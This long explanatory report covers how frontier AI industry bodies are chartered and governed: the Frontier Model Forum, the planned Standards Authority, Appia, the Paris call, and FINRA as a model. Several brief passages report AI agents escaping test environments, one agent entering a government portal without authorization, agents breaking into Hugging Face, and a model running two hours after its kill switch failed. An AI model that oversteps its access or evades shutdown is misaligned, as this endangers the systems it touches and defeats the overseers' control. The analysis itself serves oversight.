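# Industry bodies for frontier AI: how they are chartered, governed and changed

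## What an industry body for frontier AI is

An industry body for frontier AI is an organization that several competing AI companies set up, and mostly fund, to act together on the safety and security of their most capable models. The main one so far is the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In September 2026, news came out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a stronger body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (the Standards Authority). Companies have also signed joint pledges with governments, which serve some of the same purposes but have no organization to run them.

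A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. "General-purpose" excludes systems that do only one thing, such as playing chess, however well they do it. For membership, the Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model released in June 2026 has to beat the models already in wide use in June 2025, but not those released in the past year. A company some months behind the leader still qualifies. The Forum set the threshold this low to include more companies with something to contribute.

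The Australian government, which announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for frontier AI, describes it in narrower-sounding terms as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (Piper Alderman, 2026) points out that the government has not yet set any thresholds. On a strict reading, a model ten months behind the best could pass the Forum's test but fall outside Australia's description.

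The founding documents create a body and bind its members, but they differ greatly in legal force. The public announcement is the most widely read, and it usually binds nobody. The articles of incorporation bring the body into legal existence. A charter states its purpose, scope, powers and basic governance, and the bylaws set the internal rules on members, board seats, votes, fees and amendment. The membership agreement is the contract by which a company accepts those rules. If a company has made an enforceable promise to its competitors, it is probably in the bylaws or the membership agreement, and a private body can often keep both confidential.

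### Why competitors set one up

Safety work takes time. Suppose two companies could each spend three months testing a new model before release. If only one does, the other gets to market first, so both may skip the tests even though they would prefer that both ran them. A joint rule removes the reason for skipping, provided each company can tell whether the other is following it.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", summarized in the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators with permanent access to the companies, common safety standards among the leading developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, because competitors who agree on how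 to develop their products may break competition law. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not, arguing that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. September's events can be read as supporting or undermining his argument. OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns, without an industry body making it do so. But in the same month, as Fladgate recount, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta confirmed that AI agents had got out of their test environments, in some cases into live systems. Whatever incentives developers had did not prevent these incidents, though a joint body might not have prevented them either.

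One company's accident can also harm the rest. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. On 10 November the government published the recommendations of its review and announced mandatory rules and a new regulator for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. If the plan becomes law as Piper Alderman summarizes it, companies that had nothing to do with the portal will have to admit independent evaluators and report incidents quickly. A shared body is one of the few ways a company can address the business risk created by a competitor's carelessness.

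One reason companies mention less often is that a working body lets them tell legislators that the industry is handling the matter, which makes a statute look less urgent. The evidence on the Standards Authority only partly fits this motive, because the three companies first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The original report was The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which 李 relayed for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*.

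By that account, the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. The account relies on unnamed people. If they are right, the companies are setting standards because the government has not, and heading off a law is at most a side benefit.

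The motive of shaping the rules is harder to dismiss. Whoever writes the first workable standard tends to base it on what they already do, and later laws may well borrow from it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", or building barriers to keep challengers out. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the Standards Authority could become an entry barrier, above all for developers of open-source models, who might find it hard to take part in writing the standards. This danger is called capture, in which a rule-making body is steered toward the interests of those it is meant to govern. An industry body starts out close to those interests, because the companies it governs found it and pay for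 it.

One person who had worked with the Forum thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organizations because doing so is a way to respond to public alarm.

### Four kinds of arrangement

An industry body's power is better judged by what it can do when a company does not want to cooperate than by its name.

A forum that shares knowledge has little power, as its founders intend. Members pool research, compare methods and publish good practice. The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, works this way and includes universities and civil society groups as well as companies. The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower focus on severe risks such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science,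 and to help information flow among industry, government, academia and civil society. These mandates do not include disciplining members.

A standards body writes specifications, which are documents precise enough for an assessor to tell whether something passes or fails. The Appia Foundation is a clear example, though it covers AI systems in general and not only frontier models. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in June 2026 and hosts it through its Joint Development Foundation. Appia plans to turn broad international standards into testing criteria and evaluation guidelines. A company shows that its own component meets the relevant criteria, and its customers can reuse that evidence.

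Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a hiring tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to assess candidates, a contractor connects it to the personnel system, and the employer configures it. When a rejected candidate asks why they were rejected, it is unclear which of the four has to answer, and by what criteria. Under Appia's scheme, each would show that its own part conforms.

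A specification has force only when a law, a customer's contract or an insurer requires conformity, and Appia's founders expect laws and customers' contracts to do so. Clubic notes that the thirteen founders include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the criteria will cover, as well as two assessment firms and an insurer whose business depends on AI systems being insurable. These companies will either be subject to the specifications or earn money from them. Appia plans an advisory council with members from academia, government and civil society. It will also publish its specifications, which should at least make any favouritism visible.

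A self-regulatory organization goes further by writing and enforcing rules for its own industry, sometimes under a government agency's supervision. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission and can fine them or bar them from the trade. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says the body is modeled on the US regulator of brokers. But the plan reported by The Information has no government oversight, and the functions reported so far mostly involve setting standards for tests, incident reports and auditors. On that evidence, the Standards Authority would be something between a standards body and a self-regulatory organization.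 As of 4 December 2026, there was no reliable report that it had launched.

A signed pledge has no organization behind it. Companies sign a text, and what happens next depends on each of them. One example is the White House Accord (the Accord) of 29 September 2026, in which six technology companies promised internal controls and outside audit. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported it as a form of self-policing. The Paris call for AI safety and security, signed six weeks after the Accord, is another such pledge.

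### The Paris call

Heads of state and government and company chiefs signed the French-led Paris call on 9 November 2026. It follows earlier pledges, including the commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has three parts.

On evaluation, the signatories agree to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as test protocols and risk assessments. This could help outsiders, who now struggle to compare different companies' risk warnings. But the text does not specify who will run the repository or give a date for it.

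The part on responsibility sets out what developers themselves promise to do. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which leaves a company plenty of room to refuse an evaluation it dislikes. Their firmest promise is to have mechanisms that can stop a model within their control, including during training and internal use. This promise is timely, because Fladgate report that in an incident on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. But the call appoints no one to test these mechanisms, so a company could keep its word by installing a switch that does not work.

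All signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, under those authorities' oversight. This is the strongest language in the document, but it probably adds the least, because companies must already obey binding standards where they exist and have nothing to comply with elsewhere.

The last part deals with warnings. The signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious ones, both among companies and with governments. They come closest to founding an organization here, but go only as far as exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

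Critics immediately objected to the Paris Call's lack of enforcement. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the content, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Incomplete coverage is a second weakness. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but BetaKit noted soon after the signing that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not. A developer that did sign therefore still faces the problem of the two companies and the three months of testing, because some of its largest rivals are outside the agreement.

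Published versions of the Paris call differ, so it is hard to tell exactly what everyone signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society signatories. The Dutch page lists nine states and nine companies, leaving out the Japanese developer Sakana AI and all the civil society signatories. The call remains open to new endorsements, which explains the extra states but not the missing company. In the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version omits "verification", though it may just be an earlier draft left online. A body with a secretariat would keep one authoritative text, which would make it harder for a company to dispute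 what it had agreed to.

### What a founding document has to settle

The founders of any such body have to answer the questions behind these gaps, starting with who is covered. The Paris call places duties on "developers of frontier models" but never defines the term. Its signatories include Hugging Face, best known for hosting other people's models, and Synthesia, which makes AI video, and either could reasonably say that the duties belong to someone else.

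Representatives of the member companies make up the Forum's board, so the companies that would bear the burden of a demanding practice also vote on it. Founders can add independent directors, who neither work for nor represent a member, but then have to specify who picks these directors and how many votes they hold.

The body's rules also need verification, which means checking compliance with evidence that the company does not control alone. Without it, a rule rewards whichever member is most willing to slant its reports. The consequences of a breach matter just as much. They range from nothing to a published finding, a fine or expulsion, though expulsion is a penalty only if membership is worth having.

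Finally, the founders must decide how these answers can be changed. AI capabilities advance so quickly that a fixed threshold or test may be out of date within a year, so the body needs a way to tighten its rules. The same procedure can also loosen them, and the members who find a rule expensive will usually be the first to propose loosening it.

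## What the founding documents say and leave open

The founding companies can go back on an announcement without breaking a promise to any specific party. The documents that bind companies come later, and only some of them are public.

### What each text binds

A corporation files its articles of incorporation with one US state, and they limit what it may do. Delaware, where the Forum is incorporated, calls them a certificate of incorporation and sells copies to anyone. They tend to be short because the corporation has to file an amendment with the state to change them. If the corporation acts outside its stated purpose, its members or the state can sue it.

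Bylaws are much more detailed. They bind the corporation, its directors and its members. A member can sue if the board ignores them, but an outsider, such as someone harmed by a member's product, generally cannot. The *Bylaws* of TPC, a council that runs benchmarks for computer systems, have sections on members' right to inspect records, the termination of membership and the public availability of the council's standards.

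No general rule requires private bodies to publish their bylaws online, but several company-funded technology bodies do. The Rust Foundation's *Bylaws*, for example, let each top-tier company behind the programming language elect one director and vote on every matter that goes to the voting members.

State law fills the gaps in bylaws unless the drafters exclude it. The *Bylaws* of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects, give its "affiliates" only the rights that the board grants them, and state that a named section of Oregon's nonprofit law does not apply to them. A company that doesn't check for such exclusions may pay for a title and wrongly believe that it comes with a member's rights.

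The force of a charter depends on how the body is set up. In a stand-alone corporation, a document called a charter may be only a statement that the board has approved and can replace. In a project inside a larger foundation, the charter is often the main governing text, and companies bind themselves to it by contract. The Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, for example, attaches the charter as an exhibit. A company that signs accepts the current text and any amendments the fund's board later makes with the Linux Foundation's approval.

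That text is an example of a membership agreement, which the body and the company can enforce against each other. Whether one member can enforce it directly against another depends on the wording. This matters a good deal if the aim is to stop a competitor from skipping tests.

Policies come last, and companies often agree to follow them before they are written. Members of the PyTorch Foundation, which supports a widely used software library for building AI models, promise the Linux Foundation that they will follow every policy its board or the PyTorch board "may from time to time adopt". This lets a body tighten its rules without asking each member to sign again. Who votes on the board therefore matters more to a company joining today than the rules in force when it signs.

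### Three US legal forms

The Forum is a 501(c)(6), named after the section of the US tax code that exempts business leagues and chambers of commerce. *Association For Competitive Technology*, an entry in ProPublica's database of non-profits, describes the class as serving "the improvement of business conditions". Such a body works for an interest its members share. For example, one consortium writes software for registering connected devices on a blockchain. Its *Bylaws* give its purpose as "Members' common business interest", followed by the specifications it plans to develop.

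A 501(c)(6) may lobby without limit on its members' behalf, although members cannot deduct the part of their dues that pays for it. The Forum states that it does not lobby. Its legal form does not require this, so how easily the Forum could drop the promise depends on where it is written. If it is in the articles, the Forum would have to file an amendment to remove it, but if it is only on the website, someone could just delete it.

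A 501(c)(3) is a charity in the broad sense. ProPublica's *Model Forest Policy Program Inc* lists the purposes that qualify, including scientific work and "testing for public safety", which sounds close to what a frontier AI body might do. Donors can usually deduct their gifts. In return, a charity may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work or back political candidates, and it must serve the public rather than its members' private interests. A body in which competitors mainly coordinate with each other would have trouble meeting that last condition, so the founders' choice of a trade association is easy to understand. But if the members' shared interest conflicts with public safety, a trade association's legal form gives directors no particular reason to choose safety, though a clause in the articles could.

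Both kinds of body generally have to file a public annual return, Form 990. They must state on it whether they make their governing documents public, but the form does not require them to do so.

The third option is to become a project of an existing foundation instead of forming a separate non-profit. The LF Edge (2021) charter, for a group of Linux Foundation projects, sets up a "directed fund", a pot of money with its own governing board. The board must manage the fund in ways consistent with the Linux Foundation's tax-exempt status, so the foundation's legal limits on purpose and lobbying also apply to the fund. A fund like this has no tax return of its own, and its spending can't be distinguished in the host's much larger accounts.

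The Joint Development Foundation, the Linux Foundation's standards arm, uses a different structure. It tells prospective founders that each project is a "series", a separate compartment within a limited liability company. Hosted bodies of both kinds tend to use standard forms that anyone can look up. By contrast, outsiders can see that the Forum spent $73,882 on travel in its first year, but not how many votes it takes to expel a member.

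### What the Forum has published

The four founding companies announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 with objectives and conditions for joining, but left most of its institutional structure for later. In the announcement, they promised to set up an advisory board over the following months and to establish "key institutional arrangements including a charter, governance and funding" with a working group and an executive board. They also planned to consult civil society and governments within weeks.

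The Frontier Model Forum has been most open about its funding. Members pay fees, and the *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* reports revenue of $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. The Forum's governance is public in outline, with an executive director running it under a board of company representatives. The annual report names six board members, all employees of member companies, and does not mention an advisory board.

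As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's page on mission and governance summarizes what the Forum is for and who oversees it. Neither that page nor the annual report reproduces a charter or bylaws.

The best source on what happened in between is the Forum's Form 990 tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, available on Siviq, a website that republishes data on US non-profits. Asked how it makes its governing documents available, the Forum replied that it had "spent the year developing these foundational governing documents and policies". It added that its website now had more on eligibility, governance and mandate, and that it planned to do more the following year. The executive director signed the return in February 2025, about a year and a half after the announcement, so the documents existed by then, or nearly did. The Forum had told the tax authority that it would be more open,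 but the summary on its website in 2026 is a rather modest step in that direction.

The return discloses some of the content. The Forum is a Delaware corporation with a single class of voting members, each of which appoints one director. It answered no to the question of whether any of the board's decisions need approval from members or anyone else. This suggests that the board can change the bylaws alone. That makes little difference to the members, since each has a director, but it also means that no outside body has a veto.

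The Forum's conflict-of-interest policy requires every director to sign a yearly statement and some to disclose financial interests and family ties as well. This is standard for a non-profit and helps catch conflicts such as a director steering a contract to a relative. The Forum's description of the policy does not mention the more obvious conflict, that directors work for the companies the rules will cover, though the full text might.

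The Forum's tax return lists five voting directors and classes four as independent. On the form, independence depends on a director's pay from the organization and business dealings with it. An Anthropic or Microsoft employee who takes no money from the Forum therefore counts as independent, while the executive director, who draws a salary from it, presumably does not. The four independent directors all represent member companies, so the figure could mislead readers who take it to mean independence from those companies.

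The Forum had no whistleblower or document-retention policy that year, and no outside accountant had audited or reviewed its accounts. None of this is alarming for an organization that then had one employee. It would be more worrying if it were still true, because the Forum has since begun handling its members' warnings about dangerous capabilities.

The Forum spent $1.03 million in its first year, including $202,278 on legal fees, its largest expense after officers' pay. Some of those fees presumably paid for drafting the documents that outsiders cannot read. The tax return, which the Forum had to disclose by law, gives more detail on spending than the annual report it chose to publish, which only divides it into programs, administration and development.

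The Forum's tax return is consistent with what its website says about lobbying. The Forum ticked the box for bodies that did only in-house lobbying costing $2,000 or less, which would also cover a body that did no lobbying.

Forum members also signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It may well be the firmest obligation they have to one another, but outsiders know it only from the Forum's own description. The annual report describes the kinds of information the agreement covers but does not print the contract.

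### Two bodies with hosts

The Appia Foundation, which writes criteria for assessing AI systems, is a useful comparison because it shares some founders with the Forum. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the company's part in founding Appia as a response to the need for institutions that can evaluate and govern more capable systems.

Appia's host, the Joint Development Foundation, gives each new project a set of forms to complete. Companies join by signing the membership agreement, which records the options the project has chosen. The project charter contains the governance and legal terms for the project and its steering committee. Each working group's charter sets the scope and intellectual property terms of that group's work.

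The standard terms of the host, the Joint Development Foundation, make it easy to start a project. Under its *Project Charter*, a project takes effect once two steering committee members have signed, and later arrivals need the committee's approval. The foundation checks only that the project respects its non-profit status and corporate policies. In the foundation's *Membership Agreement* for Overture Maps, an open map data project, the founders chose the option that lets each steering member name one person to the committee, but Appia may have chosen a different one.

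Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, called Appia "a neutrally governed environment" at its launch. Under the standard terms, neutrality mostly means that the host leaves decisions to the steering committee, where companies hold seats.

Appia claims no regulatory authority, and meeting its specifications is a technical result that does not guarantee compliance with any law. The Appia Foundation states that whether Appia will develop or own assessment schemes is "deliberately kept flexible at this stage" and is up to the steering committee. This matters because whoever owns a scheme can decide what counts as a pass and who may carry out the assessments. Appia would be a much weaker organization if it only wrote criteria than if it also ran the scheme.

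The Agentic AI Foundation is a Linux Foundation body for open source tools that let AI systems take actions and work with other software. It began in December 2025 with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Two of the Forum's founders helped to create it, and its workings are more visible than the Forum's, though it is not a safety body.

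The Agentic AI Foundation's membership page lists the benefits of each tier. Up to eight Platinum members have guaranteed seats on the governing board, Gold members can put forward candidates for shared seats, and non-profit associates have no vote. These benefits are subject to the foundation's charter, and the foundation reserves the right to change or withdraw them at any time.

After the launch, members were still discussing how to divide decisions between the governing board and a technical committee. They were also discussing when to accept new projects and on what criteria. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that the board then appointed the technical committee, with one representative from each of the eight Platinum members. The Platinum members, which already had guaranteed seats on the board, thus also gained seats on the committee that reviews new projects. The committee records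 its meetings and lets anyone watch, but outsiders cannot expect that much access to the Forum's board.

The table compares the Forum's position on each clause with that of a body whose terms are public. "Not public" means that the Forum's announcement, governance page, annual report and first tax return do not settle the point.

| Clause | Frontier Model Forum | A comparable body |
|---|---|---|
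| Purpose | Specified: advance frontier AI safety and security | Specified: the x402 fund raises, budgets and spends money for one software project (Linux Foundation) |
| Scope | Specified in outline: mainly CBRN and advanced cyber threats | Specified: a charter for each working group sets its scope (Joint Development Foundation) |
| Powers | Not public: three mandates, but no statement of what the board can require of a member | Specified: the board manages the fund, while each technical project has its own charter (LF Edge) |
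| Votes | Partly specified: one director per voting member; majorities not public | Specified: one director per Platinum member, who also votes on members' matters (Rust Foundation) |
| Conflicts of interest | Partly specified: yearly statements; policy text not public | Specified: a bylaw on yearly statements of certain transactions (TPC) |
| Verification | Left open: applicants show a safety record, with no later check described | Left open: criteria for assessors, but no decision yet on owning schemes (Appia Foundation) |
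| Sanctions | Not public | Specified for debts: the host may refuse a company that owes it money (Linux Foundation, for PyTorch) |
| Amendment | Not public | Specified: the board amends the charter with the host's approval (Linux Foundation, for PyTorch) |
| Dissolution | Not public | Specified: all but one of the executive board must agree (the blockchain consortium's *Bylaws*) |

The Forum's founding documents are clearest about its purpose and leave the most doubt about what happens when members disagree. The other bodies look slightly better by comparison than they should, because most of them deal with software, where a member who breaks the rules mainly causes inconvenience. None of their rules covers what to do about a member whose model is dangerous, which a frontier AI body has to decide. Their example does show that companies can publish rules on voting, amendment and dissolution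 without obvious harm to themselves.

### Whether to settle matters at the start

The best argument for leaving matters open is that nobody yet knows the right answer. In July 2023 the founders could hardly have written a good threshold for biological risk into a charter. The Forum's annual report lists a preliminary classification of biological safety tests from December 2024 and a paper on biosafety thresholds from May 2025, and even that paper described an industry consensus that was still emerging. A threshold set in July 2023 would have been a guess, and the members might have spent the next 22 months defending it.

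But this argument applies to only some of the questions the founders deferred. The number of votes needed to amend the bylaws and the fate of the Forum's money if it closes do not depend on virology. Those questions were about how four companies would share power, and they would have been just as easy to answer in 2023.

A separate argument is that negotiating a full set of rules takes time, while an early announcement lets work begin and gives governments someone to talk to. The Joint Development Foundation's forms weaken this argument somewhat, since two companies can start a project by filling them in. The Forum's founders could reply that forms for writing technical specifications would not suit competitors who planned to exchange secrets about dangerous capabilities, and their legal bill suggests they needed something more tailored. That need might justify a year's delay, but it does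 not explain why the finished text should stay private.

The main argument against delay is that the founders will fill the gaps themselves, probably with fewer people watching. In its first year, the Forum drew up new admission criteria while its four founders appointed all its directors. Amazon and Meta then joined under terms that four of their competitors had written. The Forum's activities have grown in the same way. It paid no grants in its first year, but in November 2025 it awarded more than $5.2 million from the AI Safety Fund, a research fund it took over because the institute managing it was closing. Taking over the fund was sensible, since somebody had to look after the money, but outsiders cannot check what authority the Forum had to do so or what else that authority would allow.

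The same four companies would have written the charter in 2023 as well, but a critic who found a bad clause then would have had some influence. The founders needed other people's goodwill at the launch, when they were asking governments and civil society to take the Forum seriously. Three years later they need it less, so a critic who finds the clause, assuming they can get a copy, has much less influence.

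Founders could leave the tests undecided and still set the procedure for choosing them: who proposes a test, what majority adopts it, and by what date the board must publish the result. Appia has done part of this by naming the steering committee to decide on assessment schemes, but it has not set a deadline. The Forum's founders said they would establish a charter in "the coming months" but did not commit to publishing it.

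## The planned Standards Authority and its model in finance

The Standards Authority had no public charter as of 4 December 2026, so the fullest description of what it might become is the proposal it grew out of. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, made that proposal on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called on the United States to set up a body, modelled on FINRA, that would test the most capable models before their release. FINRA's power over American stockbrokers rests on a federal statute and a federal agency that supervises it, but the plan reported in the press in September includes neither.

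### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis asked for "a federally overseen public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation". A government helps to run a partnership but only supervises a self-regulatory organization. Hassabis did not name the agency that would take on either role.

Benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier, and a developer with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would then encourage it to publish model cards (documents on how a model works and how it performed in tests), defend itself against hackers, vet key staff and put enough money into safety research. Hassabis expected companies to want the label for its prestige. That may be true of a startup that has just caught up with the leaders, but Google and OpenAI hardly need the prestige.

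Next, the developer voluntarily shares its model with the body, up to 30 days before release. The body tests it, with federal agencies and the US national laboratories taking part where national security is at stake. The tests cover the model's abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and whether it tries to get around its guardrails or deceive people. Hassabis's wording makes 30 days a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch could arguably claim to have cooperated.

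Hassabis suggested revising the tests perhaps every quarter and dropping those that had become too easy. The body would consult developers on the first tests, but later it would write its own and keep them secret. Otherwise a company could train its model on the questions and pass without making the model any safer. The body would need a lot of computing power and staff about as good as the companies' own, so Hassabis wanted it to have substantial funding, mostly from industry.

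In the last step, the assessment would change from voluntary to mandatory. Once it had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass it before deploying a frontier model in the United States. This would apply to foreign models and to open ones, which anyone can download, but not to less capable models from startups or universities. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis did not specify who would judge whether the assessment works. If the body did, it would be deciding whether to give itself the power to block deployments.

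In the essay, Hassabis also described the board only briefly, saying it would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In the interview behind Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said the board would have an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, as well as seats for industry and government. The majority matters because, under the essay's description alone, company executives could outnumber the independent members.

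The proposal came just after a bad month for relations between the developers and Washington. According to Axios, the Trump administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Developers that saw this happen to a competitor have a commercial reason to prefer a review of known length, whatever they think about safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted binding regulation, but he wanted a government agency, like the one that regulates aviation, to have the power to block unsafe models.

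### How FINRA works

In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which added a section on brokers' associations to the Securities Exchange Act. The section allowed an association to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, and to regulate its own members under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939. It became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms.

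Before registering an association, the SEC must find that it can enforce the law and its own rules, that members have a fair say in choosing its directors, and that its fees are reasonable and fairly allocated. Its disciplinary procedure must also be fair, and its rules may not burden competition more than the purposes of the Act require. This last condition gives a small broker a legal argument to bring to the SEC if it thinks large brokers have written a rule to keep it out. A small AI developer with the same complaint about the Standards Authority would have to go to the antitrust authorities or the press.

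Nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the public must belong to FINRA. Brokers could originally stay outside the association, and from the 1960s the SEC directly regulated those that did. Congress ended that option in 1983. Because no rival association is open to ordinary brokers, a firm that FINRA expels generally has to shut down. Hassabis thought the move from voluntary to mandatory under his own plan "could quickly follow", whereas in finance it took 45 years.

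FINRA writes its own rules, but most take effect only after the SEC approves them. FINRA files the proposed text, the SEC publishes it, and anyone may comment. The SEC then has 45 days, or 90 if it extends the period, to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer proceeding, which can take the total to 240 days. If it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. Fee changes take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

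This timetable would be too slow for tests of AI models. If Hassabis's standards body had to file each quarterly revision and the agency took its full 240 days, the next two revisions would be ready before the first came into force. A workable version would probably leave the tests themselves to the body and have the agency approve only the procedure for changing them, including who may propose a change and what majority is needed to adopt it.

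FINRA's staff examine member firms on a regular cycle and visit the riskier ones more often. Firms must hand over records, and their employees must answer questions. Refusing is itself a violation, and FINRA can bar a person from the industry for it. FINRA has no power to summon outsiders, so it relies on the requirement that anyone who wants to work as a broker accept its rules.

Most disciplinary cases end in a settlement. When a firm contests the charges, a panel hears the case, normally one hearing officer employed by FINRA and two members from the industry. The panel can censure, fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court of appeals.

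Member firms fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, registered staff and trading. They do not control the board, because FINRA's bylaws require more governors from the public than from the industry. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms, so the biggest brokers cannot take all seven. As a further check, the SEC can remove individual directors or revoke FINRA's registration.

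FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years while he ran the largest Ponzi scheme in history. The fraud took place in his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to inspect, although its own 2009 review concluded that examiners had come across facts worth pursuing. The body Hassabis plans could have a similar gap in its oversight, because its review is tied to a model's release. A reviewer who receives a model a month before launch is too late to stop anything it did in the laboratory three months earlier. The agents that broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face, for example, did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, as 李 notes.

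### The challenge in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*

The arrangement is also open to constitutional challenge. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a government agency keeps control over how the body uses it. FINRA's defenders point out that the SEC approves FINRA's rules and reviews its penalties. Critics reply that some penalties cause harm before the SEC reviews them.

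Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, was one of those critics. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled for misusing customers' money and securities, and told it to stop the conduct at once. While Alpine was appealing within FINRA, enforcement staff accused it of violating that order thousands of times and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it immediately. Alpine went to court in 2023, arguing that FINRA was exercising government power without adequate supervision, and that its hearing officers were in effect federal officials who had not been appointed as the Constitution requires.

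In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion order or the time for requesting a review had passed. An expulsion otherwise takes effect immediately, and a favorable SEC decision a year later is of little use to a broker that has already had to close. The court held that Alpine was likely to succeed in challenging expulsion before SEC review. It refused to stop FINRA's proceeding, because Alpine had not shown that its other claims justified an emergency order. One of the three judges would have halted the whole proceeding.

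In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to take the case, so the appeals court's ruling stands and the broader claims remain with the lower court. The appeals court ruled only on temporary relief, so it did not settle whether FINRA's structure as a whole is constitutional. In the meantime, FINRA can keep fining and suspending its members.

For AI, the ruling matters most at Hassabis's last step. If developers had to pass a private body's test to enter the US market, that body would have a power much like expulsion. A refusal might set Google back one product cycle, but it could put a smaller developer with only one model to sell out of business, and that developer would have an argument close to Alpine's. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the private body run the tests while a federal agency makes the final decision. The agency would then need enough experts to evaluate the results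 itself, and to do so quickly, because a model can lose much of its commercial value during a long review.

As reported, the Standards Authority would be voluntary and have no government backing. It would therefore avoid the constitutional problem, since it would have no government power to misuse, but it also could not keep an unwilling company's model off the market.

### How it became an industry project

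Hassabis had expected the government to take part. Before publishing, he spent months briefing the Trump administration, other developers and European officials. He told Axios that "the noises I've been hearing are very positive" and that he would ideally like the body to be working before the end of the year.

The White House then drafted an executive order, but it stalled, and accounts differ on why. 李 stresses the public opposition of Zuckerberg and Huang, while Stan writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations may be right, since opposition from two such powerful executives could well have weakened support for the draft in the White House. But both accounts rely on the same report by The Information, so they do not confirm each other. 李 adds that Congress was making slow progress before the November midterm elections and that the White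 House was not pushing for new AI rules.

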